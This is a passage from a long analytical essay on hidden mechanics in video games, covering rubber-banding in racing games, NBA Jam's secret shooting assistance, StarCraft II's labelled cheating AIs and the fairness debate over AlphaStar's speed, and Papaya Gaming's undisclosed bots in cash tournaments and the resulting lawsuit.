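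Scheurle discussed the collection in a 2018 talk, *Good Game Design is like a Magic Trick*. Scheurle argued that a game has to feel good to play, and that secretly stacking the odds in the player's favour is sometimes the best way to achieve this. Denzer quotes Scheurle in a later interview, *ArenaNet Lead Designer Jennifer Scheurle talks hidden game design & transparency*, as saying that some of these practices appear in games that are 10 to more than 25 years old, yet designers still "don't have words for them".

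Players and developers reacted differently to the collection. In *Appreciating the magic (and power) of hidden game mechanics*, a report on the talk, Wawro (2018) writes that many people, especially players, were "a bit shocked" to learn how their favourite games worked, while many developers were excited to share their tricks. Wawro gives no numbers for either group. When an audience member asked whether publishing such tricks was wise, Scheurle replied that designers should always be ready to explain their work, and that doing so was valuable "even if it causes conflict". Scheurle thus defends hiding a mechanic during play, but not from people who ask about it.

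### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The main defence of secrecy compares hidden help to stage magic, where a trick fails once the audience knows how it works. Players who know that their last bit of health is worth more than it appears may no longer feel that they have barely escaped. But some help still works when players know about it. Coyote time saves a late jump whether or not the player has heard of it, and an enemy's harmless first shot still warns the player to take cover. Secrecy is essential only where the benefit depends on a false belief. Researchers have since run experiments on whether disclosing help spoils it.

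The comparison with magic is weaker on consent, because people at a magic show have come to be fooled and know there is a trick, even if they can't see how it works. Nothing warns an XCOM player that a displayed 85% chance to hit may really be 95%. The number also looks like information to base a decision on, whereas a magician's audience seldom has to act on the illusion.

False odds can lead to a poor choice. Suppose a Fire Emblem player can raise the displayed chance of a hit from 80% to 90% by moving a soldier onto more dangerous ground. The real chances are 92.2% and 98.1%, so the move adds only about six points instead of ten, which may not justify the danger. The display still ranks attacks in the right order, but it misleads when the player has to weigh a better chance of hitting against something else.

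Players may also misjudge their own skill. Meier wanted them to feel above average, and players who do not know about the help will naturally credit their wins to good tactics. The mistake does little harm to someone playing for fun, but it matters more when players use those wins to decide whether they are ready for a harder setting. Aegeri called the jump from Normal to Classic "a gigantic cliff", because players met stronger enemies and lost their secret bonuses at the same time.

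Designers who want to avoid both angry players and false numbers have changed the role of luck in their games. Julian Gollop, designer of the original X-COM (1994), later made Chaos Reborn, a game of duelling wizards in which even a giant rat has a 10% chance of killing a dragon. In his magazine column, *The Gollop Chamber*, he recalls that the studio did its best to warn buyers about the randomness, but a significant group hated it despite the warnings, and the game's reviews suffered. Gollop eventually added a mode with no randomness in spells or combat, and the bad reviews faded, though long-term players still preferred the original. He prefers "honest and open use of random numbers" but suspects that this is now a minority taste.

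Solomon took a different approach in a later superhero game, Marvel's Midnight Suns. Stevivor's *XCOM's randomness doesn't work in Marvel Midnight Suns, says Firaxis* reports that the heroes' attacks always succeed, and that luck determines which cards the player draws before choosing an attack. The game therefore doesn't need to display a chance to hit.

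## Racing and sports games that keep the contest close

XCOM's hidden bonuses offset bad luck. In racing and sports games, the problem is instead that one side often gets so far ahead that the rest of the contest is dull. A driver who is far ahead or far behind has nobody to race. Many designers therefore use rubber-banding, which speeds up or slows down computer opponents to keep them close to the player.

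### A rubber band in one formula

A simple version takes one line of arithmetic, which the program repeats many times a second for each computer car:

speed = base speed × (1 + k × gap ÷ D)

The gap is how far the player is ahead of the car, and it is negative when the player is behind. D is the distance at which the effect reaches full strength, and k is the largest change in speed. The program keeps gap ÷ D between −1 and 1, so the effect stops growing beyond D.

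Suppose k is 0.1, D is 200 metres and the car's base speed is 200 km/h. If the player is 100 metres ahead, the fraction is 0.5 and the car gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% extra speed, so it drives at 210 km/h. If the player is 200 metres or more ahead, it drives at 220 km/h. If the player is 100 metres behind, it slows to 190 km/h.

A player who is steadily 3% faster than the car's base speed builds a lead of 60 metres, where the car's bonus is also 3% and the lead stops growing. Without the bonus, the same player would win a ten-kilometre race by about 290 metres. At this speed 60 metres is only about one second, so a two-second mistake near the finish loses the race. The same mistake on the first lap hardly matters, because the car slows down until the player has caught up. Only a player more than 10% faster than the car's base speed can keep extending the lead.

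### What players can measure

Players can't see k or D, but they can look for signs of a rubber band, such as rivals' lap times that rise and fall with the player's own, or cars that exceed their stated top speed after falling behind.

A player of Forza Horizon 4, a 2018 racing game, described a test for the first sign in the forum thread *Rubber Banding Is Ridiculous*. The test is to drive a three-lap race normally, then restart it and wait on the grid for about 45 seconds before driving, and compare the leading computer car's times in the two races. The player reported that the leader took considerably longer in the second race. Under the formula above, a leader that normally finishes in six minutes could take up to six minutes and 40 seconds.

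Another player in the thread posted three test races and concluded that computer cars slowed down for the player but never sped up to catch up. Others were sure that the cars did speed up, and one complained of being passed by standard cars going far faster than those cars could go. However, a computer driver may have an upgraded car, so being overtaken in an ordinary race is weak evidence that the game boosts its cars' speed.

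A player of Gran Turismo 7 ran a cleaner test around April 2025 and posted it in 05XR8's *Gran Turismo 7 Custom Race thread*. The game has a "Boost" setting that controls how strongly computer cars catch up, and the player set it to "weak". The player reached 218 km/h in an unmodified Honda Civic at the end of a long straight in Tokyo. Sophy, the game's machine-learned driver, reached about 228 km/h in the same Civic when it was far behind, 4.6% faster. Slipstreaming can't explain the difference, because there was no car just ahead. When the two swapped cars, the player's Civic still reached only 218 km/h, however far behind it was.

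A second player in the thread raced Sophy over five laps in identical cars. When a much faster third car led the race, the player beat Sophy by five seconds. Without that car, the player led but could not get more than about a second ahead, despite lapping slightly faster than before. Some players now add a very fast "rabbit" car to their races so that the human isn't in front.

### Mario Kart's open rule

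Mario Kart, Nintendo's kart-racing series, openly gives drivers who are behind better items from the boxes on the track. In his Game Developer column, Johnson gives the example of a leader who receives a shell useful only against other leading cars, while a driver at the back may get a bullet that carries the kart to the middle of the pack. Johnson thinks players accept this because the game is open about it and because they know they will get the same help if they fall behind.

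The Gran Turismo 7 bonus had two separate problems, since it was hard to see and unavailable to the human player. Announcing it would have fixed only the first. Mario Kart gives stronger items to racers who are further behind, and human players can both benefit from this rule and use it deliberately, for example by hanging back.

Mario Kart also makes a hidden adjustment, though. Its computer drivers vary in skill to match the player, as Dash points out in *Elastic Happiness*. Dash, who says he is a very good player, defends this and suspects that people who complain would also object to letting a nephew win now and then. But an adult who lets a nephew win chooses to. One of the Forza players disliked the hidden slowdown for that reason, and wanted to win "because I won", not because a computer driver had waited.

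### How designers describe their methods

Black Rock, a Disney studio, published an unusually full account of how it kept races close in Pure, its 2008 off-road racing game. Jimenez, who worked on the game's computer riders, writes that the team rejected rubber-banding because players easily spot it and because one late mistake can undo a whole race. The studio had used it before. In a talk reported in GamesIndustry.biz's *Rubber banding is "not fair and not fun"*, Iain Gilfeather, Pure's lead gameplay programmer, said the studio's earlier ATV games had to give computer riders extra abilities.

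In Pure, each computer rider has skills rated from 0 to 1, for things such as landing tricks. The program assigns the rider a target point on the track, some distance ahead of or behind the player. It then raises or lowers the rider's skills in proportion to the distance from that point, up to a limit of 150 metres. The targets move during the race:

| Group | Riders | Target at the start | Target at the end |
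|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 4 | 500 m ahead of the player | level with the player |
| Middle | 4 | 250 m ahead | 250 m behind |
| Back | 4 | level with the player | 500 m behind |
| Close | 3 | level with the player | level with the player |

A rider from the advanced group who is 400 metres ahead at the start would slow down under the simple formula. In Pure, this rider gets better because the target is 100 metres further ahead. As the targets slide backwards, the player passes one group after another and reaches the leaders for the last fifth of the race. There, the program gradually stops raising riders' skills above their initial levels, so a player who makes a small mistake near the finish loses little.

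Jimenez writes that "it doesn't feel like the group is letting you pass", though that is roughly what the group is doing. He concedes that an early version was arguably just rubber-banding with some variations, and that the team called it something else because "rubber banding" had a bad reputation. The final version still ties every rival's performance to the player's position. It is fairer in one respect, since the difficulty level limits how far skills can change, and a player who rides badly will finish well behind the leaders. But Gilfeather described the aim as having "no easily spotted race management", which only covers what players notice, so a studio that says it has dropped rubber-banding may still use a subtler form of it.

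Dan Greenawalt, creative director of Microsoft's Forza series, explained in an interview reported by Dexerto that when computer cars got too far ahead, the program added weight to them and altered their aerodynamics. It removed these handicaps once the player came within a certain distance. Added weight is harder to detect than a car exceeding its top speed, because the heavier car still obeys the game's physics.

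Dave Mark, writing about Black Rock's later game Split/Second, argues that a game's main attraction sometimes depends on rubber-banding to keep the cars together. Drivers in Split/Second wreck their rivals by setting off explosions beside the track, which they can't do to a car half a lap away. The case for rubber-banding is weaker in an ordinary racing game. Ghost Games received so many complaints about "AI catch-up" in its 2015 Need for Speed that it promised changes and eventually removed the effect in a patch, according to The A.V. Club's *5 Games Totally Ruined By Rubberbanding AI*.

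### NBA Jam and the Chicago Bulls

NBA Jam, a two-on-two basketball game that Midway released in arcades in April 1993, applied the same idea to shooting. Its lead designer, Mark Turmell, explains the motive in an oral history, Sports Illustrated's *NBA JAM* (2017). Arcade players had to keep paying to continue a game, and tests showed that they stopped when one side was far ahead, whether they were winning or losing. Turmell therefore added a system that the team called "CPU Assistance". (A similar suspicion, that a game was adjusting its difficulty to make people spend more, later led players to sue the publisher of the FIFA football games.)

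Players learned about this system almost at once. Vance and Henderson (1993) explain in *How to WIN at NBA JAM!*, an online guide they kept updating, that the computer lowered a team's chance of making a shot by one percentage point for every point of its lead, and raised the chance for the team behind. A team leading 21–5 would make a 50% shot only 34% of the time. One of the two writers had held that lead against the computer, then started missing shots and lost by five points.

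The guide also gives a secret code, "Fair Shake", which "turns off the computer's rampant cheating". An edition from 1 May 1993 already contained corrections to it. The code worked only on newer machines and only when people played each other, so someone playing alone against the computer could not turn off the assistance. Another code displayed the chance of each shot going in.

Home players later got a menu option to turn the assistance off. In the follow-up game, it was on by default, according to Sega Retro's page on *NBA Jam Tournament Edition*. When Electronic Arts remade NBA Jam years later, a reviewer for OSFTW complained that this option was missing.

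The game had another rule that the code-hunters did not find. Turmell grew up in Michigan as a Detroit Pistons fan and was making the game in Chicago while the Bulls dominated basketball. In a video interview quoted in NBC Chicago's *NBA Jam Designer Admits Programming Bulls to Miss Late-Game Shots Vs. Pistons*, he said he had put in "special code" so that the Bulls would miss last-second shots against the Pistons. In an earlier account, which appears in Uproxx's *NBA Jam Was Rigged Against The Chicago Bulls*, he made the slightly weaker claim that such shots in a close game would "average out to be bricks", or misses.

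John Carlton, another developer, wasn't sure whether Turmell had done it. He told Sports Illustrated that he always played as the Bulls against Turmell's Pistons and usually lost, "so maybe he actually did that". The developers bet cash on these test games, and Carlton says he lost at least a couple of hundred dollars.

"Nobody really detected it at the time," Turmell said. The 1993 guide supports this. It lists four things that affect a shot (a hot streak, the distance, the defence and the lead), but not the team or the clock. Yet its writers were in touch with Turmell and had noticed that he made the Pistons the strongest team in the game.

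The general assistance was easier to notice than the Bulls rule because it worked throughout every game and for every team. The Bulls rule affected only last-second shots in one matchup, where a miss surprises nobody. A player who normally makes 40% of such shots will miss five in a row about 8% of the time by chance. The rule also decided who won close games rather than keeping games close. Players had good reason to think they understood how the game helped the losing side, but they didn't know the designer had also added a rule out of loyalty to his team.

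### Opponents advertised as honest

Turn 10, the studio behind Forza Motorsport, made fairness a selling point for the 2023 game. In *Forza Motorsport's New AI and Physics Make Every Race Competitive*, Esaki (2023) wrote that to match the fastest humans, the studio had to build opponents "without any cheats, hacks, and rubber banding". The computer drove each track 26,000 times to find the fastest line, and a separate controller followed that line using the throttle, brake and steering. Players could set the difficulty from 1 to 8, with 8 considered "unbeatable". Esaki added that the drivers would make natural, unscripted mistakes, such as braking too late.

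Players could check this promise with the waiting test from Forza Horizon 4, which works on any racing game. A DSOGaming writer remembered the rubber-banding in Forza Horizon 5 and wanted to play Forza Motorsport before believing the claim. TechRadar's *This AI improvement changes everything in Forza Motorsport* welcomed the new opponents before launch. In *Forget all that 'Car-PG' stuff*, a preview for PC Gamer, Iwaniuk thought the opponents were the reason to play, but he enjoyed them for being "chaotic".

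Players who complained about the chaos had a point. *Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* (Turn 10 Studios, 2025) acknowledges that in traffic the AI drivers collided, left the track and did things that a professional would not do. The studio had already reduced their unnecessary braking. These are failures of skill, and the post neither mentions secret help nor repeats the promise of 2023. The drivers had learned the fastest way around an empty track, which was of limited use when another car was in the way. To fix this, the studio trained them on several lines through each track instead of giving them a bonus.

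Gran Turismo 7 players similarly took the menu setting "Boost: Off" as a promise of no rubber-banding, but in 2025 several reported that computer cars still caught up. One player ran a 40-lap race at Monza with Boost off. After the player's only pit stop, the computer cars slowed so much that the player went from eleventh to first within a lap. Then a car in fifth place set a lap three seconds faster than the player's best. Fresh tyres might account for some of that speed, since the computer drivers stopped twice, but they don't explain why the whole field had slowed down. Repeating the Civic test with Boost off would be a better check, because it compares the same car on the same straight.

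## StarCraft: labelled cheating and the dispute over AlphaStar

Blizzard put the word "cheater" in the difficulty menu of StarCraft II (2010), whereas Turn 10 advertised an opponent that did not cheat. StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and raise armies on a map covered by fog of war. According to the fan-maintained StarCraft Wiki, the top difficulty level was at first called Insane, and the first expansion replaced it with three levels. Cheater (Vision) can see the player's units through the fog. Cheater (Resources) can too, and also gets extra income later in the game. Cheater (Insane) has both advantages from the start.

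The computer's workers bring back two extra units of minerals or gas on each trip. A worker normally carries five minerals, so the computer's worker brings back seven, or 40% more. The bonus doesn't use up the deposit any faster, so a field that would give the player 10,000 minerals gives the computer 14,000.

Players who see "Cheater (Resources)" in the menu know before the match begins where the extra difficulty comes from. Those who want a fair fight can pick Elite, the level just below, which gets no such help. Blizzard also changed the achievements, the game's badges for beating the computer, so that the hardest one required a win over Elite instead of Insane, which cheats.

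A player's choice does not excuse every kind of cheating, however. Warzone 2100, another real-time strategy game, doubles the computer's oil production on its Insane setting. *AI Cheating*, a guide for programmers of the game's computer opponents, calls this "not controversial" because the player chose the setting. It ranks other cheats by how much players resent them. Letting the computer see the whole map causes little argument, but giving it free energy is controversial. Letting it complete research instantly is "massively controversial and often despised", so the guide recommends this only on Insane and says programmers must document it.

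This ranking resembles the complaints about Civilization, where players minded steady discounts much less than finished Wonders. StarCraft II's cheating levels get only the milder kinds of help, vision and steady income, so the honest label may not be the only reason players reacted calmly. In a thread on Blizzard's forum, *AlphaStar Program Change In Versus AI Mode*, one player described attacking the computer in two places at once and finding defenders in both. Another poster replied with a matter-of-fact list of what the cheating levels receive. The first player suspected that the opponent was really AlphaStar, whose advantages had caused a much bigger argument.

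### AlphaStar's ten wins

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaStar to play StarCraft II against professionals. When it announced the project with Blizzard in 2016, DeepMind wrote that programs should have to play "within limits of human dexterity", because computers can act extremely fast without showing any intelligence.

On 24 January 2019, DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced that the program of that name had beaten two professional players five games to none each. The games had taken place the month before, and DeepMind showed recordings on a livestream. Dario Wünsch (TLO) specializes in Zerg, one of the game's three races, but played as Protoss, the only race AlphaStar had learned. Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa) was one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. DeepMind said the matches took place "without any game restrictions". The Escapist objected that the human players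 faced many restrictions, and all ten games were indeed Protoss against Protoss on a single map.

AlphaStar's neural network received a list of the visible units and their properties, and sent back commands that named units and gave coordinates, instead of looking at a screen and using a mouse. Unlike the game's official cheating AIs, it could not see through the fog of war. But it saw every part of the map outside the fog at once, while a human sees one screenful in detail and has to move the camera to look elsewhere. AlphaStar therefore used no actions to look around, and could more easily fight in several places at once.

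DeepMind disclosed this wider view in its announcement and compared it to playing with the camera zoomed out. It argued that the program still had something like a focus of attention, because it switched between places about 30 times a minute, much as the two professionals did. That similarity is weak evidence about the advantage, because AlphaStar, unlike a human player, could still see the previous place after switching.

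### Why the average speed was misleading

Players usually measure speed in actions per minute. DeepMind published averages of 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It also reported an average delay of 350 milliseconds between AlphaStar's observations and actions. PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss* accepted the natural reading that a program slower than TLO had not won through speed.

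Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a clarification to its graph. TLO's figure was so high because he used rapid-fire keys, and AlphaStar's effective bursts were sometimes faster than either player's.

DeepMind had also released the replay files, which list every command in a game, so outsiders could check what the program had done in those bursts. Korzekwa (2019) examined them in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* for AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress. In the second game against MaNa, the human player was faster than AlphaStar, averaging 270 actions a minute to its 180 and reaching a rate of 615 to its 495 over the busiest five seconds.

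MaNa, however, acted fastest early in the game, when he was switching between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders, perhaps to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar acted fastest in battle, where it moved soldiers individually, concentrated fire on the weakest enemies and used special abilities at the right instant.

An average can hide this. Suppose a ten-minute game includes one minute of decisive fighting. A program that averages 180 actions a minute performs 1,800 over the game. If it performs 500 of them during the fight, it averages about 144 a minute the rest of the time. A human who averages 270 a minute over the game and performs 300 during the fight averages about 267 the rest of the time. The human is 50% faster over the whole game, but the program is 67% faster during the fight.

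DeepMind had capped AlphaStar's speed, but only on average. The limit was 600 actions a minute over any five seconds, so the program could bunch 50 actions together at any point in that period.

The human averages also include many actions that achieve little. Korzekwa found that Serral, a leading professional, made 100 actions in ten seconds. About a third of them came from repeating the same command, which a player can do by holding down a key. As a rough test, Korzekwa played two matches against the computer, one normally and one with as many pointless clicks and key presses as possible. Korzekwa's average rose from 50 actions a minute to 130, but the matches went about equally well.

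For a comparable human figure, Korzekwa looked at five-second peaks in action rate during combat in 15 replays of games between professionals. These peaks were usually between 200 and 350 actions a minute, and no player clearly exceeded 450 with useful combat actions alone. One winner's recorded combat peaks never went above 215. In each of its wins against MaNa, AlphaStar's combat peak was close to 500 or higher, and it did not have to aim a mouse.

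Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match and was probably why it won, though this was harder to prove than many critics assumed. The analysis relied on Korzekwa, who was not an expert player, judging by eye whether a player was mainly fighting, but a gap between about 300 and 500 leaves considerable room for error.

DeepMind had drawn the opposite conclusion in its announcement, crediting the wins to "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making" and denying that faster clicking or the wider view explained them. As evidence, it reported that a new version, which had to move a camera, performed almost as well on an internal ranking. But this test changed what the program could see without isolating the effect of its speed. The ranking also came from games between programs, where clicking faster than any human gives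 no advantage against an opponent that clicks just as fast.

Boing Boing summarized Aleksi Pietikäinen's theory of what caused the bursts. AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games, so it also learned the human habit of clicking more than necessary. Pietikäinen thought that DeepMind could not remove this habit and had to set the cap high enough to allow for it, and that the program then learned to use the spare actions in battle. He was guessing at DeepMind's reasons, but the company did say that imitation had shaped how fast the program clicked.

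### The loss to MaNa

The livestream on 24 January ended with a live game between MaNa and the version of AlphaStar that used a camera. MaNa won by harassing AlphaStar's base with a transport ship. AlphaStar marched its whole army back each time the ship approached and forward again each time it withdrew, and did not find a better response during the game.

Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* emphasised that the program lost as soon as it had to do without one of its superhuman advantages. But besides the change to its camera, the new version had trained for seven days, half as long as the versions that beat MaNa in December. In DeepMind's tests, programs with about that much training lost 94% of their games against the later ones. It is also possible that every version had the same weakness and MaNa needed six games to find it.

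Korzekwa thought the camera and the short training were more likely causes. The program seemed less willing to split its army and less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map, as one would expect of a player who can no longer see both at once. One game isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The result casts some doubt on DeepMind's internal ranking, which had placed the camera version well above MaNa.

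### New limits and anonymous games

DeepMind spent the following months on a version with tighter limits. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues published the result in Nature in October 2019, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They write that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness" in such matches, so they worked out the conditions with professional players and Blizzard.

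The new AlphaStar used a camera-like view and could make at most 22 separate actions in any five seconds, less than half of what the old cap allowed. Each camera move counted as one action. A second DeepMind post, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), explains that one action can combine a selection, an ability and a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. The new cap, equal to 264 actions a minute, could therefore appear in the game's own statistics as nearly 800.

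AlphaStar averaged between 200 and 259 actions a minute, depending on its race, while its human opponents averaged between 234 and 317. Its highest peak was 1,192, compared with 4,199 for the humans. These peaks are hard to compare, as they were in January, because holding down a key can produce thousands of actions a minute. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that converting between the two kinds of action is difficult and that a computer can precisely carry out different actions from one instant to the next.

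They also list advantages that remained. AlphaStar could select any group of its units anywhere on the map, and could target places outside its camera view more accurately than a human can, though they report that it did not seem to exploit either ability. It also had disadvantages, including a delay of about 110 milliseconds in responding to what it saw. It had to decide in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later but sometimes several seconds, so something unexpected could happen before its next look.

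TLO approved the conditions and said that playing this version "feels very fair". He had joined the project by then and is one of the paper's authors, so his verdict was not independent. But he had lost to the January version, which put him in a good position to compare the two, and he said the new limits made AlphaStar feel very different.

The researchers tested how much speed mattered in a simplified setting with one map and one race. Stricter speed caps made the program significantly weaker. Looser caps also made it weaker, possibly because it spent its training perfecting its control of soldiers instead of learning a wider range of strategies. Speed therefore affects both how well a program carries out a plan and which plans are worth learning. This makes it hard to separate how much of a win came from speed and how much from good decisions, as both DeepMind and its critics had tried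 to do.

In July 2019, Blizzard announced that AlphaStar would play on the game's European ladder, a ranked competition that matches players of similar skill. Blizzard Entertainment's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* explained that players would meet the program only if they opted in, and could change their minds at any time. To keep players using their normal strategies, nobody would tell them which opponent was AlphaStar or how often it played. A loss to the program would lower a player's rating like any other loss. Most players opted in.

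Some players recognized AlphaStar anyway, at least afterwards. Korzekwa describes how Lowko, a Dutch player who broadcasts his games, beat an opponent that behaved oddly once it had lost the match, lifting its buildings into the air and dropping workers into his base to fight. On the replay he saw that it had never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts good players use to select their units. Other players posted dozens of replays in which control groups were also missing. The program was now slow enough to pass for a human during a match, but it had no keyboard and so no need for shortcuts, and this was visible in its replays.

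DeepMind stopped testing a partly trained version after 50 of its 60 games as each race because players had identified its account. Its rating was still rising at that point. For the final version, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts.

AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, it ranked within the top 0.15% of the region's 90,000 players. Its best rating, as Protoss, was 6,275. Vinyals and colleagues also checked their method by calculating TLO's rating from his recent games, and got 6,334. Their formula for the chance that a player rated r beats a player rated s is Φ((r − s) ÷ 568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives AlphaStar a Φ(−59 ÷ 568), or about 46%, chance of beating TLO.

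The January version had beaten TLO in all five games, but he was playing his weaker race, so comparing the two results does not measure the effect of the limits. The later result was still more modest. AlphaStar was now about as good as a professional, and it was easier to believe that it had won by playing StarCraft well.

The anonymous test may still have made AlphaStar look stronger than it was. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the test did not measure how the program would do against people who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses, as MaNa had done. Such conditions were normal for the ladder, where players often face strangers. Players had agreed to the secrecy in advance, and DeepMind published all the replays afterwards.

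### What would have to be equal in a fair match

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) divides fairness between humans and programs into seven dimensions. The last column of this table applies them to AlphaStar, using figures from DeepMind's publications.

| Dimension | What the two sides would need to share | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The same view of the game | A list of units; the whole map at first, a camera view later |
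| Output | The same actions, speed and precision | Direct commands with no mouse or keyboard |
| Experience | The same amount of practice | Up to 200 years of play for each January version |
| Knowledge | The same access to what others have compiled | 971,000 recorded human games for the final version |
| Compute | The same processing power | 32 specialized chips for 44 days to train each program, one graphics processor to play |
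| Psychological | The same exposure to fear and fatigue | None |
| Common sense | The same general knowledge of the world | None, which favours the human |

Canaan and colleagues observe that contests between humans normally regulate only input and output, for example through weight classes and bans on certain substances. People treat the rest as skill, and may admire a player who has studied more or stays calmer. This helps explain why critics of AlphaStar complained more about its clicks and its view of the map than about its 200 years of practice. DeepMind's new limits also applied only to what the program saw and how it acted.

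Canaan and colleagues conclude that no contest can be completely fair, because equality in all seven dimensions would require a machine that is practically a flesh-and-blood human. They still see value in such contests, and they take a more practical standard from researchers who plan football matches between robots and people, which is to preserve "the essence of the game". If the robots win, most people should agree that they won at football. By that standard, AlphaStar's lack of nerves matters little, but its bursts of speed matter a lot, because StarCraft's designers balanced the game for human hands.

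Canaan and colleagues also cite the objection to such limits that AlphaStar was meant to develop methods for real-world problems, where a program should use every advantage it has. This is a good reason to build a fast program, but people still need to know the conditions of the match to judge whether the program won by planning well or by clicking fast. Similarly, anyone reading a language model's test score needs to know what software was helping the model.

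OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2, shows how published conditions can improve a contest. In 2018 it played a reduced version of the game, with fewer characters, no fight against a powerful monster that often decides matches, and invulnerable couriers to deliver equipment. Players knew about these restrictions and complained about them on forums. OpenAI then dropped most of them but kept the limited choice of characters. The program lost to professionals that summer and beat OG, the world champions, in April 2019.

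OpenAI had also given the program a reaction time of 200 milliseconds, roughly a human's. The AI researcher Mike Cook nevertheless saw it interrupt spells and coordinate attacks in ways that looked impossible for people. The delay reproduced only part of what slows a human down. The program could read the health of every unit in sight without clicking on it, and could specify an ability and its target in one step. An article in Motherboard compared it to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy". Tournaments have disqualified human players for using programmable mice.

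After beating OG, OpenAI let the public play openly against the program for four days. It won 99.4% of its competitive games, but one human team beat it ten times in a row. AlphaStar's anonymous opponents had no such chance to learn how to beat it.

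## Computer players presented as human opponents

AlphaStar's opponents had agreed to play against a disguised program, but studios that put bots into ordinary online matches seldom ask for consent. Studios use bots partly because a match needs enough people of similar skill at the same time, and a new or fading game may not have them. Suppose ten suitable players a minute join the queue for a 100-player match. The first player waits ten minutes for the match to fill. If bots take 60 of the places, the wait drops to four minutes.

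Bots also let more people win. In a match among 100 equally good humans, each has a 1% chance of winning, so a player has about a 40% chance of winning at least once in 50 matches. If half the places go to bots too weak to win, that chance rises to about 64%. Beginners who might otherwise lose for weeks get some early wins, which the studio hopes will keep them playing.

### Announced and disguised bots

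Epic Games announced in September 2019 that it would add bots to Fortnite, a 100-player shooter, and start matching players by skill. Epic said that the bots would behave much like people, that players would meet fewer of them as they improved, and that competitive modes would have none. But the game did not mark individual bots, so players knew that some opponents were programs but not which ones.

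Nintendo released Mario Kart Tour, a racing game for phones, in the same month. The other drivers had what looked like strangers' usernames, but they were all computer drivers, because the game had no multiplayer mode until March 2020. Players who knew that could work out that their opponents weren't human, but the usernames suggested that they were.

In early 2025, players of Marvel Rivals, a team shooter, began discussing suspected bots among the opponents they met in unranked matches after several losses in a row. They pointed to odd names, stiff movement and hidden match histories. None of these signs proves much alone, since human beginners also move stiffly and anyone may hide a profile. Several of them together, across a whole team and just after a losing streak, are much better evidence. Players can also check whether an opponent's account ever appears again.

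Someone who unknowingly beats a bot in a free game loses little besides the satisfaction of having beaten a person, though experiments suggest that people treat a teammate differently when they believe it is human. Players who have paid to enter a game have more at stake.

### Papaya's cash tournaments

Skillz, an American company founded in 2012, runs phone games in which people pay an entry fee and compete for cash. Papaya Gaming, an Israeli company, entered the same market in 2019 with games such as Solitaire Cash. Each player receives the same cards and plays alone, and the highest scores win. Because players never see an opponent move, a fake player needs only a name, a profile and a score. Papaya's bots consisted of only these, and its algorithms assigned the scores, according to *false advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award* (Tushnet, 2026), a law scholar's account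 of the final rulings in Skillz's lawsuit against Papaya.

Papaya used two kinds of bot. "Liquidity" bots filled empty places so that a tournament could finish quickly. "Tailored" bots fixed the result for one player. To guarantee that the player would win, lose or finish at a chosen rank, Papaya made every other participant a bot and controlled their scores, according to a company document quoted in *Skillz Platform Inc. v. Papaya Gaming, Ltd* (Cote, 2025), the ruling that sent the lawsuit to trial.

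This gave Papaya a stake in the result. In a hypothetical game where 20 people pay $5 each and the company pays out $85 in prizes, it keeps $15 whoever wins. If instead one person pays $5 to play against 19 bots for a $40 prize, the company loses $35 if the person wins and gains $5 if a bot wins, and it can decide which happens.

Papaya, however, advertised on the Solitaire Cash website that it had "no vested interest in who wins or loses". On its app store pages, it promised opponents of the same skill level, "so the game is totally fair and skill-based". It also said in its help pages that it could not manually change how it matched players.

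Some players suspected that they were playing against bots. Kelley Drye's *Game Company Hit with $420+ Million False Advertising Verdict*, a law firm's summary, notes that when people raised this suspicion online, Papaya often replied without confirming or denying it. But between 2021 and 2023, its customer service told complaining customers more than 200 times that "we do not use bots". When one customer asked whether every opponent was real, the reply added that controlling tournaments manually would be unfair to other players.

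Papaya's internal messages suggest that the bots' winning margins had exposed them. One employee wrote that "the margin of their winnings should be smaller and less obvious to our players". Executives had the bots' profiles changed to look more human. The company removed posts about bots from its Facebook group, and a co-founder ordered staff to close the account of a suspicious player who "smells like trouble".

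Cote, the federal judge in the case, had to read disputed evidence in Skillz's favour because Papaya was asking to win without a trial. But Papaya did not dispute the central facts, that it had used bots from 2019 until at least November 2023 and had used some of them to control who won.

Tushnet reports evidence from the April 2026 trial that tailored bots operated in more than 630 million of the 2.6 billion tournaments Papaya held from 2021 to 2024, or about a quarter. Participants included over 13 million bots and about 11 million people. Over half of those people played in at least one tournament that Papaya had set up for them to lose, and more than 7.3 million played in at least one set up for them to win. Papaya might let a player on a losing streak win to encourage them to keep paying. It advertised $6.7 billion in prizes but paid customers about $2 billion, because its own bots "won"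 the rest.

### What Papaya said in its defence

Papaya argued that its advertisements never expressly ruled out bots, and that words such as "fair" and "players" have several meanings. Its expert concluded that skill mattered more than chance in its tournaments even with bots. That may be true on average, but in a tailored tournament Papaya could decide the result no matter how well a person played.

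Papaya responded to the point about its "vested interest" by saying that it made less money from sessions with bots, since bots pay no entry fees, and that people received more prize money overall because of the bots. The invented example is consistent with the first claim, since the company can earn at most $5 from the session with bots but $15 from the full one. However, a company may accept losing money on one session if the win brings the player back for many more. Papaya's own documents describe quick results as a way to get players to spend their winnings on further tournaments.

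A company witness called the 200 denials "an unfortunate mistake" by an outside customer support firm. The executives did not confirm this and invoked their Fifth Amendment right not to answer questions that might incriminate them.

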